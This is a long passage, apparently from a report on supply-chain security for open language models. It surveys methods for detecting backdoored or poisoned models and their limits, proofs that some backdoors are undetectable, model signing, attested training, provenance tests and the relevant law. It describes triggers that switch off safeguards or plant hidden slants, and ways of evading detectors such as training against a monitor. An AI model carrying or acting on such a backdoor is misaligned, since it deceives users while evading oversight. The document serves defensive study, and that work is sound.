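The scanner's passing all 13 clean models is only weak evidence that it rarely raises false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags a share p of clean models will pass 13 in a row with probability (1 − p)¹³, which is 5% when p is about 21%. So a scanner that flags one clean model in five could still have produced this result by luck. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 clean models without a false alarm.

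Even a 1% false alarm rate would be a serious problem for a hub. Düzgün counted about 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026, and a scanner with that rate would flag about 32,700 clean ones. If 100 repositories contained a fixed-output backdoor and the scanner found 88 of them, in line with its test results, only about one in 370 flagged repositories would have a backdoor.

The scanner names a suspected trigger, so a person can check a flagged model by trying the trigger and reading the answers. At five minutes per model, checking 32,700 false alarms would take one person about 68 working weeks. If the hub scanned only the 1.5% of repositories that receive almost all downloads, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 490 false alarms, which one person could check in about a week. The check is quick if the trigger makes the model write the same hostile sentence every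 time, but takes longer if it only makes the model's code somewhat less secure.

A hub that did this would have to scan a model again whenever its files changed or its popularity rose, and would miss attacks aimed at a few users of an obscure model.

### Comparing a model with a trusted one

A tester who also has a trusted model can look for differences between it and the suspect one. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) compares a fine-tuned model's weights with its base model's. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) monitors a LoRA adapter while it runs on a trusted base model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean model to imitate the suspect one and looks for prompts on which the imitation fails. The table gives the results each paper reports for its method.

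| Method | What the tester needs | What it found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison | The model, its base and many ordinary chats | 93–100% of triggered chats in eight set-ups, 67% in a ninth | Under 1% of ordinary chats |
| Adapter monitoring | A separate adapter, a trusted base and 40 ordinary prompts | 98.5% of triggered prompts | 3.4% of ordinary prompts |
| Activation matching | The model, a clean public model and about 10,000 ordinary prompts | Unusually high scores for triggered prompts in all eight backdoored models | No rate given |

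### Directions of change in the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and split each table of differences into components, ordered by strength. The strongest components tend to correspond to what the model learned in fine-tuning. The method takes the 20 strongest from each of two tables per layer, and each component gives a direction to monitor. While the model processes ordinary chats, the monitor records the highest and lowest similarity between the model's internal activity and each direction. It then flags any new input that produces a similarity outside the range for any direction. Youssef and colleagues used a similar decomposition to find edited facts.

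The false alarm rate depends on how many chats the monitor has seen. If the new chat is of the same kind as the n − 1 before it, it has a chance of 1/n of setting a new highest value for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new lowest one. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about:

2t / n

The 7-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 has 28 layers, which gives 1,120 directions. Guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 224,000 chats, but the actual rate can be much lower because one unusual chat may set records in many directions at once.

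The formula holds only if new chats resemble the earlier ones, and they did not when Boisvert and colleagues tried the method on their tampered agents. The method caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of ordinary customer-service tasks and all ordinary web-browsing tasks. Most of the 1,000 examples used to set the normal range for customer service came from a general collection of tool use, so airline bookings looked abnormal. Because the method flagged every web-browsing task, its perfect detection rate there is not evidence that it can distinguish attacks from ordinary tasks.

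Zhong and Raghunathan think the 67% result in the table is low because some of that model's trigger words also appeared in the ordinary chats, which would have widened the normal range. When they repeated the test with different trigger words, the method did much better. The monitor could miss a slant on student loans for the same reason, because ordinary chats are likely to include questions about loans.

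A tester can also use the directions to audit a model before anyone relies on it, by reading the chats with the most extreme similarity to each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through three popular models. For Qwen2.5, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two for each of the others. They then gave all three models prompts that suited emoji. Qwen2.5 used emoji in 50% of its answers, and the other two used them in 26% and 6%. Qwen2.5 also had six directions that concerned politics, such as Chinese political essays, while the other two models had none.

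An audit is more likely to detect a common topic, because the chats will contain examples of it. It cannot find a trigger that never appears in the chats, and it can miss topics that do appear. One of the other models, OLMo, had political material in roughly 2–4% of its published training data but no political direction. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the material may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

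The method normally needs the base model, which most uploaders don't name. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to the fine-tuned weights alone, it detected every trigger in some models and did little better than guessing in others.

### Spikes inside an adapter

A LoRA adapter makes the comparison easier because its changes are in a separate file. The adapter first compresses the model's internal activity into a short list of numbers, then expands it again. Obidov and Guo found that a trigger often causes a sharp spike in this short list at a few tokens. They measure the spike with:

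s = M ln(1 + M/a)

M is the largest activity at any token in the prompt, and a is the average. An ordinary prompt with an average of 1 and a maximum of 2 would have an s of 2.2, while a triggered prompt with an average of 1.2 and a maximum of 8 would have an s of 16.3.

An adapter changes many tables in the model. LoRAScan monitors only the 5% where s varies least between ordinary prompts, because an unusual value stands out most there. When it monitored all of them, it rejected 81.2% of triggered prompts, down from 98.5%.

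The method judges individual prompts while the model is in use, so it does not tell a user whether to trust the adapter. All 75 adapters in the main test contained backdoors, so the test does not show how LoRAScan behaves with an adapter without a backdoor. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, then among a million prompts LoRAScan would reject about 98 of the 100 triggered ones and about 34,000 ordinary ones, so a rejection would be very weak evidence of tampering. That many false rejections may be acceptable for an agent with access to passwords, but they would irritate a student using a homework chatbot, who would have one of every 30 ordinary questions rejected on average.

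LoRAScan also requires the adapter as a separate file. If the publisher has merged the adapter into the full weights, the short list of numbers no longer exists. The tests used trigger words and phrases, and included backdoors that made answers more negative. A slant across a whole common topic would be harder to detect, because the method relies on the backdoor staying inactive on the ordinary prompts used to set its threshold.

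### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues start with a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune it until its internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts closely matches that of the suspect model. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The tester then runs both models on a new set of prompts and calculates how far apart they are on each:

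score(x) = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖

Here rₗ(x) and sₗ(x) are the lists of numbers that the imitation and the suspect compute for prompt x in layer l. The double bars denote the distance between the lists, and the sum covers all layers. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the two lists.

This method can give clues to a trigger that the tester never typed. In one tampered model, the trigger was a user expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. A tester who read the highest-scoring prompts could have guessed roughly what to try next.

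The researchers also planted a backdoor that made the model favour redistribution only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Triggered prompts scored 7.0 standard deviations above the average, the lowest figure for any of the eight backdoors. Related prompts that did not meet both conditions scored 3.7 standard deviations above it.

These scores are not detection or false alarm rates. The researchers treated the top 5% of the 518 prompt groups as unusual, which is about 26 groups in any model, tampered or not. A person still has to read the highest-ranked groups and decide whether any points to a hidden behaviour. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which a tester who knew nothing about the backdoor might have left out.

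The method is most likely to miss a trigger that is an arbitrary phrase with no related topics. The imitation fails on the phrase itself, but the tester has no clues that lead to it. Differences can also come from ordinary training, especially when the clean model is not the suspect's own base, because two untampered models may refuse different requests. The tests covered only models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and each audit requires training a complete model.

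The approach may nevertheless complement Microsoft's scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised training text in a backdoor they had trained themselves, so the scanner would have had little evidence to use. When they trained the Harry Potter model to avoid their own detector, its backdoor became much less effective, appearing on at most 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%.

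### Testing with answers alone

A user without the model's files cannot make any of these comparisons. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called BEAT for such users. The tester starts with a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, adds each incoming message to it, and checks whether the model still refuses. If a message contains a trigger that switches off the model's safeguards, the model refuses much less often.

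In the original experiments, BEAT had an average AUROC above 99.6%. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered message gets a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one. Zhong and Raghunathan then tried BEAT on five other tampered models, with its threshold set to flag 2% of ordinary chats. It caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered messages. They attribute the difference to their ordinary chats being more varied than the 100 short prompts used in the original false alarm test.

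BEAT also had mixed results in Obidov and Guo's tests. It caught 94% of messages that switched off the safeguards of a tampered Llama 2, but at most about a third on the other four models. It caught almost none of the triggers that made a model refuse harmless requests, which is understandable, since such a trigger doesn't make the model stop refusing the harmful request. For the same reason, BEAT would probably miss a trigger that only adds a product recommendation.

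### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better tests may not fix all of these failures. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases no practical test can detect a backdoor. Their results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on typical applications, but altered ones are so rare that random checks will not find them.

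A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if no test that runs in a practical amount of time can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing would. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of the result.

The first method works on any classifier, but it escapes detection only if the tester can do no more than submit inputs and read the outputs. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The attacker builds a signature check into the classifier. When small details of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, form a valid signature, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer. If forging signatures is infeasible, a tester without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the tampered classifier and the original disagree.

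The second allows the tester to examine all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of model. In both, training begins with random calculations, and the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for one kind, called random Fourier features, assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The proof for the other, a neural network with a single hidden layer, assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. Most cryptographers would accept assumptions of this kind, but nobody has proved them.

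If their assumptions hold, the two results rule out a general test that can certify any possible classifier as free of backdoors. Neither result proves that someone can hide a backdoor in a modern chatbot's weights from a tester who has the files. Both are consistent with the success of Microsoft's scanner, which found backdoors that researchers had planted by ordinary fine-tuning.

The proofs also give little protection to a distributor who wants to influence ordinary conversations, because ordinary inputs must almost never trigger an undetectable backdoor. A model that recommends one lender to everyone who asks about student loans fails this condition, and comparing its answers with the base model's would expose it. The theorem applies to an attacker who can send a secret signal to the running model, such as a customer of the bank, but not to a propagandist who depends on strangers to raise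 the right topic.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) identifies a large group of backdoors that cannot have this kind of protection. If an attacker plants a trigger rule only by labelling training examples as triggered or ordinary, the model learns the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can repeat the training and get a model that recognises the trigger about as well. If the attacker's model misses 8% of triggered inputs and wrongly responds to 0.5% of others, the defender's version should be wrong on no more than 8% of inputs. Making the rule too complicated for the defender to learn this way would also prevent the attacker from planting it.

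Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. Training planted the simpler rule, and the defender could recover it. For the harder rule, both training and recovery failed.

The result doesn't help someone who has just downloaded a suspicious model, because they have no labelled triggers. It could help after an attack, when investigators have collected many triggered inputs and want to block new ones. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write the rule directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training, as Goldwasser and colleagues did. Someone who controls the whole model can use either route, though both are harder than ordinary fine-tuning.

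### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method works when the right answers follow a regular pattern. Suppose a model should return the last two digits of three times any number from 0 to 99. It is right about every number except 40, for which an attacker has made it return 00 instead of 20. A user who wants the answer for 40 can pick a random number, such as 17, and ask about 57 and 17 instead. The model returns 71 and 51, and the difference is 20, which is correct. The attack could affect the result only if one of the two numbers the user asked about happened to be 40. Repeating this with other random numbers and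 taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which number the attacker chose.

The proofs cover tasks whose true answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, and some simple yes-or-no rules. They assume only that the suspect model is accurate on average. The method does not yet extend to chatbots, because no comparable formula connects the right answer to a question about the French Revolution with the answers to other random questions.

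More general remedies have weaker guarantees. The 2022 paper shows that an attacker can make the signature-based backdoor survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor that relies on tiny changes, but the user has to know roughly how large the changes are, and too much noise makes the model useless. A training company could also prove mathematically that it had run an agreed procedure with properly chosen random numbers, though this would take much more computation. Such a proof would suit a bank that orders a model, but not someone who downloads a finished one from a stranger.

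Replacing a compressed copy of a public model is simpler than testing it. The user can quantize the laboratory's original weights themselves and doesn't need to find out whether the copy had a backdoor. A model with a rare skill is harder to replace, because the user may have to train a trusted base model in that skill. The training data would have to come from a source other than the suspect model, whose answers could pass on a slant.

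## Proving where a model came from, and who answers for it

Quantizing a laboratory's weights protects a user only if the files came from that laboratory. Someone who downloads a stranger's derivative instead also needs to know which model the stranger started from and what they did to it. Different tools address these questions, but none of them shows how the model behaves.

| Question | Tool | What remains unknown |
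|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the publisher released? | Hashes and digital signatures | Whether the publisher is honest |
| Which model did it come from? | Statistical tests of descent | Whether the later changes do harm |
| What did somebody do to it? | Attested training and bills of materials | Whether the training data was sound |

### Checking a downloaded copy

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. With the common SHA-256 method, the code has 64 characters however large the file is. Changing a single weight gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

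Suppose the company behind the study-help chatbot downloads the laboratory's 65-gigabyte release. It calculates the hash of its copy and compares all 64 characters with the hash on the laboratory's website. If they match, the copy is identical to the file from which the published hash was calculated. But if the hash is on the same page as the file, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too.

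A digital signature closes this gap. The laboratory keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key:

s = Sign(private key, H(file))

Check(public key, H(file), s) = valid or invalid

Here H(file) is the hash and s is the signature. An intruder who replaces the file can't produce a valid s without the private key. The company must also confirm that the public key belongs to the laboratory, since anyone can create a key pair. IBM handles this for its Granite models by telling users to specify the expected IBM identity when they run the check.

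A model usually consists of several files, so signing only the weights would leave the chat template unprotected. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file in a release and signs the whole list with one signature. (OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group.) If the list includes the template and the tokenizer, changing one line of either makes verification fail.

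The format works with several kinds of key. One option is Sigstore, a free signing system that links each signature to a login, such as an email account, and records it in a public log, so publishers don't have to guard a key for years. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial in which Google's model hub, Kaggle, signed each model automatically during the upload, using the uploader's account as the identity.

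Large publishers have begun signing their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Most compressed files come from volunteers, however, and in August 2026 Liu and Tsai complained that no signature links these files to the original weights. Experience with ordinary software suggests that progress will be slow. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, cites a study of 1,523 reports about a related standard, which found that complexity and unclear communication were the main obstacles to adoption.

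### Valid signatures on bad files

The volunteer who trained a model to recommend one lender can give it a valid signature. The signature shows that the file came from the volunteer's account and that nobody has changed it since.

Google (2023) argued that signing makes attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because the tampered model would either fail the signature check or lead back to the attacker. This holds if the attacker claims to be EleutherAI and the user checks for EleutherAI's signature. But an attacker could also sign as "EleuterAI", and a user who overlooked the missing letter would see a valid signature. Tracing the upload to a throwaway account might not identify the attacker.

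An honest publisher can also sign a bad file after a break-in. Nesbitt describes a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software. The project's own release process produced the first malicious versions, with valid records of their origin. The attackers uploaded later versions using a stolen access token, and those had no such records. The records did not protect the first victims, but they helped investigators work out how the attackers had released each version.

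The signing system can also fail. On 3 December 2026, the security company Chainguard published *No, not RSA-2048*, which disclosed a flaw in Sigstore that let anyone with one stolen login token forge valid signatures indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported the flaw to them, but users who have not updated their software may still be exposed.

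Compressing a model changes its hash even when the conversion is honest, so users can't verify the volunteer's 20-gigabyte file with the laboratory's signature for the 65-gigabyte release. A suspicious user can repeat the conversion with the same software and settings and compare the results, as Patodiya did with the broken Ollama files. Few people will do this, because it requires handling the large file they wanted to avoid.

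Model hubs could quantize models themselves instead of relying on volunteers. Nesbitt notes that the Linux distributions Debian and Fedora build programs from source code on their own machines and sign the result, so their users needn't trust a file built on a contributor's laptop. A hub could likewise quantize a laboratory's signed weights on its own machines and sign the compressed file as a faithful conversion. This would not, however, stop a backdoor designed to appear when the model is compressed.

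### Training on a machine that keeps a record

Signatures don't show how a publisher made a model. Attested training is meant to show this, using hardware that records the training data and code.

AICert, the tool that Mithril promoted in its PoisonGPT article, relies on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that measures the software a computer loads. The process has four steps:

1. The publisher specifies the base model, the training code and the data.
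2. AICert starts a rented cloud machine with a known set of software, and the chip records hashes of that software.
3. The machine fine-tunes the model and calculates the hashes of the inputs and of the finished weights.
4. The chip signs a certificate that ties the inputs to the output.

A user can then check that the downloaded weights match the certificate. If a publisher trained on one dataset but claimed to have used a cleaner one, the user could tell from the hashes. The user still has to trust the company that runs the cloud machine, which Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* lists as a trusted party.

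Mithril Security released a version of AICert, but the company's *AICert v1.0* describes it as a proof of concept that covers only fine-tuning. An undated Mithril product page says AICert is under development and invites people to sign up for a test version. The page may be older than version 1.0, so it is weak evidence about what became of the tool.

*PAL*M* (2026) extends attestation to graphics processors and to running finished models, using Intel's protected virtual machines and NVIDIA's H100 chips, and reports that the method is efficient. The H100 is a data-centre chip, though, so a volunteer who fine-tunes models on a gaming computer would have to rent suitable hardware.

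A valid certificate can still describe a tampered model. According to Mithril's overview, AICert certifies only that certain code ran on certain data, and somebody must check the content of both separately. If the volunteer's dataset contains 600 answers recommending one lender, the chip will record its hash just as it would for any other dataset.

The certificate is most useful when the publisher also releases the data. Anyone could then search it for the lender's name. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, inspecting training data worked better than questioning the model. If the data stays private, a hash shows only that the publisher used a particular dataset, which nobody else has seen. Some harmful data would pass inspection even if it were released. For example, the dry economics answers that shifted GPT-4.1's politics contained nothing a reader would obviously reject.

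### Testing whether one model descends from another

Descent tests need no cooperation from the publisher. They help a user find the right base model for a comparison when the publisher lists none, and help investigators find the descendants of a model that turns out to have been tampered with.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models were trained independently by using the fact that training starts from random numbers. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units in an arbitrary order. If two laboratories train models separately, unit 1 in one model has no special relation to unit 1 in the other. Fine-tuning changes the units but not their order, so each unit in a derivative still resembles the unit in the same position in its parent.

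The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks how well the pairs preserve the units' order. With only ten units, two unrelated models would produce a perfectly ordered match by chance once in about 3.6 million tests (10 × 9 × … × 1). The test gives an exact p-value, which is the probability of a match at least this good if the models are unrelated.

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models in all 210 pairs and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One derivative had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its parent. The test doesn't show which model came first, and two models fine-tuned separately from a common parent also count as related.

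Someone can defeat this version by shuffling the units after fine-tuning and moving the connecting weights to match. The model then gives exactly the same answers, but its units no longer line up with the original's. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that realigns the units before comparing them. It separated related from unrelated models even when the researchers simulated an attacker who retrained whole layers, but its scores are no longer exact probabilities.

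*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool for identifying a model's parent, the base model it was derived from, by comparing small samples of its weights with samples from 37 well-known base models. For a 15-gigabyte model, the tool reads about 100 to 300 megabytes. In the paper's test, it identified the right parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With so few cases, the actual false alarm rate could still be nearly 3%, and the tool could miss one parent in five.

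The tool also works on GGUF files. A four-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to its full-precision parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. But at four bits or fewer, the tool can't distinguish rounding errors from light fine-tuning. It also labelled one openly fine-tuned model a quantized copy because the training had changed its weights so little. A tampered file could therefore pass as a plain conversion of the right parent.

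The same samples can reveal what went into a merge. Most merging methods add up the parents' weights in fixed proportions, so the merged model's sample y should be roughly:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

Each x is a parent's sample and each α is that parent's share of the merge. For one merge with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. An investigator could use the tool to find an undeclared tampered parent, but only if that parent is on the list of candidates.

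A tester who has no weights can compare answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the suspect model and a possible parent the same random prompts and calculate how often they agree on the next token:

μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) / (number of prompts)

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester measures how often the suspect agrees with each of several other models. If the suspect agrees with the candidate on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with any other model on at most 48%, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

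| Test | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, first version | Both models' weights, with the same design | All 69 related pairs found among 210 |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of the weights | 13 of 13 parents found, 0 false alarms in 107 comparisons |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to about 3,000 prompts | 80–90% of derived models found, 5–10% of positive results wrong |

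Nikolić and colleagues found more derived models when they used more prompts, but they also got more false positives because the test began to pick up weak similarities between unrelated models. They only used models with at most 4 billion weights, and they did not test the method against people who deliberately disguise a model's origin.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) proposes a different clue, the order of the training examples. Language models retain stronger traces of examples from late in training than of earlier ones, so a laboratory that recorded the order can check whether a suspect model's answers show stronger traces of the later examples.

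A false result can damage an honest publisher. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Bin Adil and Aamir put the usual range for unrelated models at roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied the accusation, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis. *SELF* (2025) warns that an accuser can rig some tests by choosing inputs that make unrelated models look similar. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) finds that existing weight-based methods fail to separate models in many cases.

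Tests that compare weights can't detect distillation, because distillation transfers no weights. Even a correct result may do little to expose deceptive distributors, because they often advertise the parent model's famous name. PoisonGPT was derived from GPT-J, so a descent test would have confirmed the part of its description that was true.

### Lists of ingredients

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model or product, such as its base model, datasets and licences. It is mainly useful after an incident. If somebody discovers a backdoor in a popular derivative model, a company with complete lists can search them for every product that contains that model. *AI Supply Chain Integrity* (Hemingway, 2026) presents these lists as a way for organisations to see what their systems contain.

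Software can also enforce rules based on the list. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, describes a computer cluster that reads the list before admitting a model. In his demonstration, the cluster rejected a correctly signed model because of its licence. The same kind of rule could reject models with no named parent, which would exclude most models on Hugging Face.

A list depends on the honesty of the person who writes it, and a distributor who planted a slant in a model will leave it out. Signing the list prevents others from changing it but doesn't make it accurate. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, presents AICert as a step towards lists whose entries users can verify. Even a verified entry would only identify a dataset, and somebody would still have to read the dataset to check it for a slant.

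### What hubs check and remove

Hugging Face's checks mostly concern code. Its *Malware Scanning* page says that the hub scans every file each time an uploader changes a repository, although KIberblick reported that the virus scan does not cover large files. *2024 Security Feature Highlights*, also from Hugging Face, describes further checks for dangerous commands in older weights files and for passwords left in the files by mistake. The hub also displays results from JFrog's scanner.

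A hub can also confirm who runs an account and mark it as verified. If users look for the mark, this would help them avoid accounts whose names are misspellings of trusted ones, but it is no more evidence of how a model behaves than a signature is. A volunteer may also have no company or website for the hub to verify.

Removal depends heavily on what the uploader admits. According to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, Hugging Face's content policy forbids models meant to damage systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In October 2026 the company removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other models from the same developer stayed up, including one described as refusing only 7.5% of harmful requests.

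The policy is easiest to apply to uploaders who advertise the harm. When a model has a hidden preference for one lender or party, moderators have no description of the harm to read, and the rules 何 describes don't clearly cover it. Hugging Face's position may change, since Stokel-Walker reports the company's purchase by NVIDIA, which already signs its own models.

### The EU's rules for people who modify models

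The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers must publish a summary of the training data, have a copyright policy, and document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, though many open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it for serious risks and report incidents, even if the model is open-source.

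Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, they need only document their own changes and new training data. According to the law firm Freshfields, if they can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

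Very few modifications come near this limit. Suppose a laboratory trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. At six calculations per weight per token, a common estimate, training took 7.2 × 10²³ calculations. The limit for a modifier is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the whole model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ calculations, a millionth of the limit. Editing one fact or adding a line to a chat template takes far fewer.

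The limit is based on the size of a change, not the harm it does, so almost none of the attacks on finished models described so far would make the attacker subject to these duties. The laboratory's duties cover the model it released, so they would not normally make it answerable for a backdoor that a stranger added.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines on modifiers are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

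Other parts of the Act apply no matter how much computing power a modifier uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a ban on harmful manipulation and deception, in force since February 2025, which might cover a model built to deceive its users. The ban would probably not cover a mildly slanted answer about shoes. Changes that the EU approved in June 2026 add a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. This ban takes effect in December 2026 and could apply to people who alter image models for that purpose.

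### Product law and computer crime

A company that sells a product built on a tampered model is easier to find than an anonymous uploader, and product law mostly concerns the company. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to exercise due diligence over third-party components, and OpenSSF (2026) offers a tool to help document such checks. Most of the Act's duties, as adopted in 2024, apply from December 2027. A downloaded model would probably count as a component, and a company that had checked neither the model's signature nor its template would struggle to show due diligence.

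A new EU directive on defective products covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business, so a person who suffers harm would normally claim against the company, not the volunteer. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, such as those of a student who took out an expensive loan on a chatbot's advice.

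Computer-crime law fits malware better than altered answers, because a false statement about the moon landing doesn't damage a computer. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly send code or commands and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, or to gain unauthorised access to one. It could apply to the fake models that stole passwords, and probably to weights trained to make an agent steal them.

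The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, which could include selling hidden recommendations in a model presented as neutral. A secret political slant with no commercial purpose would be harder to challenge under the Act. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so it covers almost no one who republishes models.

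These laws also require a defendant, and nobody has identified the person behind the AI agent that uploaded malware in November 2026.

### The burden on honest volunteers

Strict duties on everyone who republishes a model would fall mainly on people who have done nothing wrong, and an attacker with a throwaway account would ignore them. If every compressed copy required a safety test and legal documents, many volunteers would stop publishing them, and people with ordinary computers would have fewer good copies to choose from.

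Strict liability would also punish people for harm that no available test could have reliably detected. For example, a volunteer who faithfully compresses a model prepared with Egashira and colleagues' method creates the harmful file without knowing it.

The Commission gives similar reasons for its high limit. It says the limit lets most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. Its spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that many European businesses do not develop their own general-purpose models.

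Lighter duties would be much easier for volunteers to meet. A hub could require uploaders to name the parent model and the conversion software, and it could sign the upload automatically, as Kaggle's trial did. Attackers would lie, but investigators could test their claims. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports an inconsistency only when the weights contradict a publisher's stated parent, so it cannot report one when the uploader names no parent.
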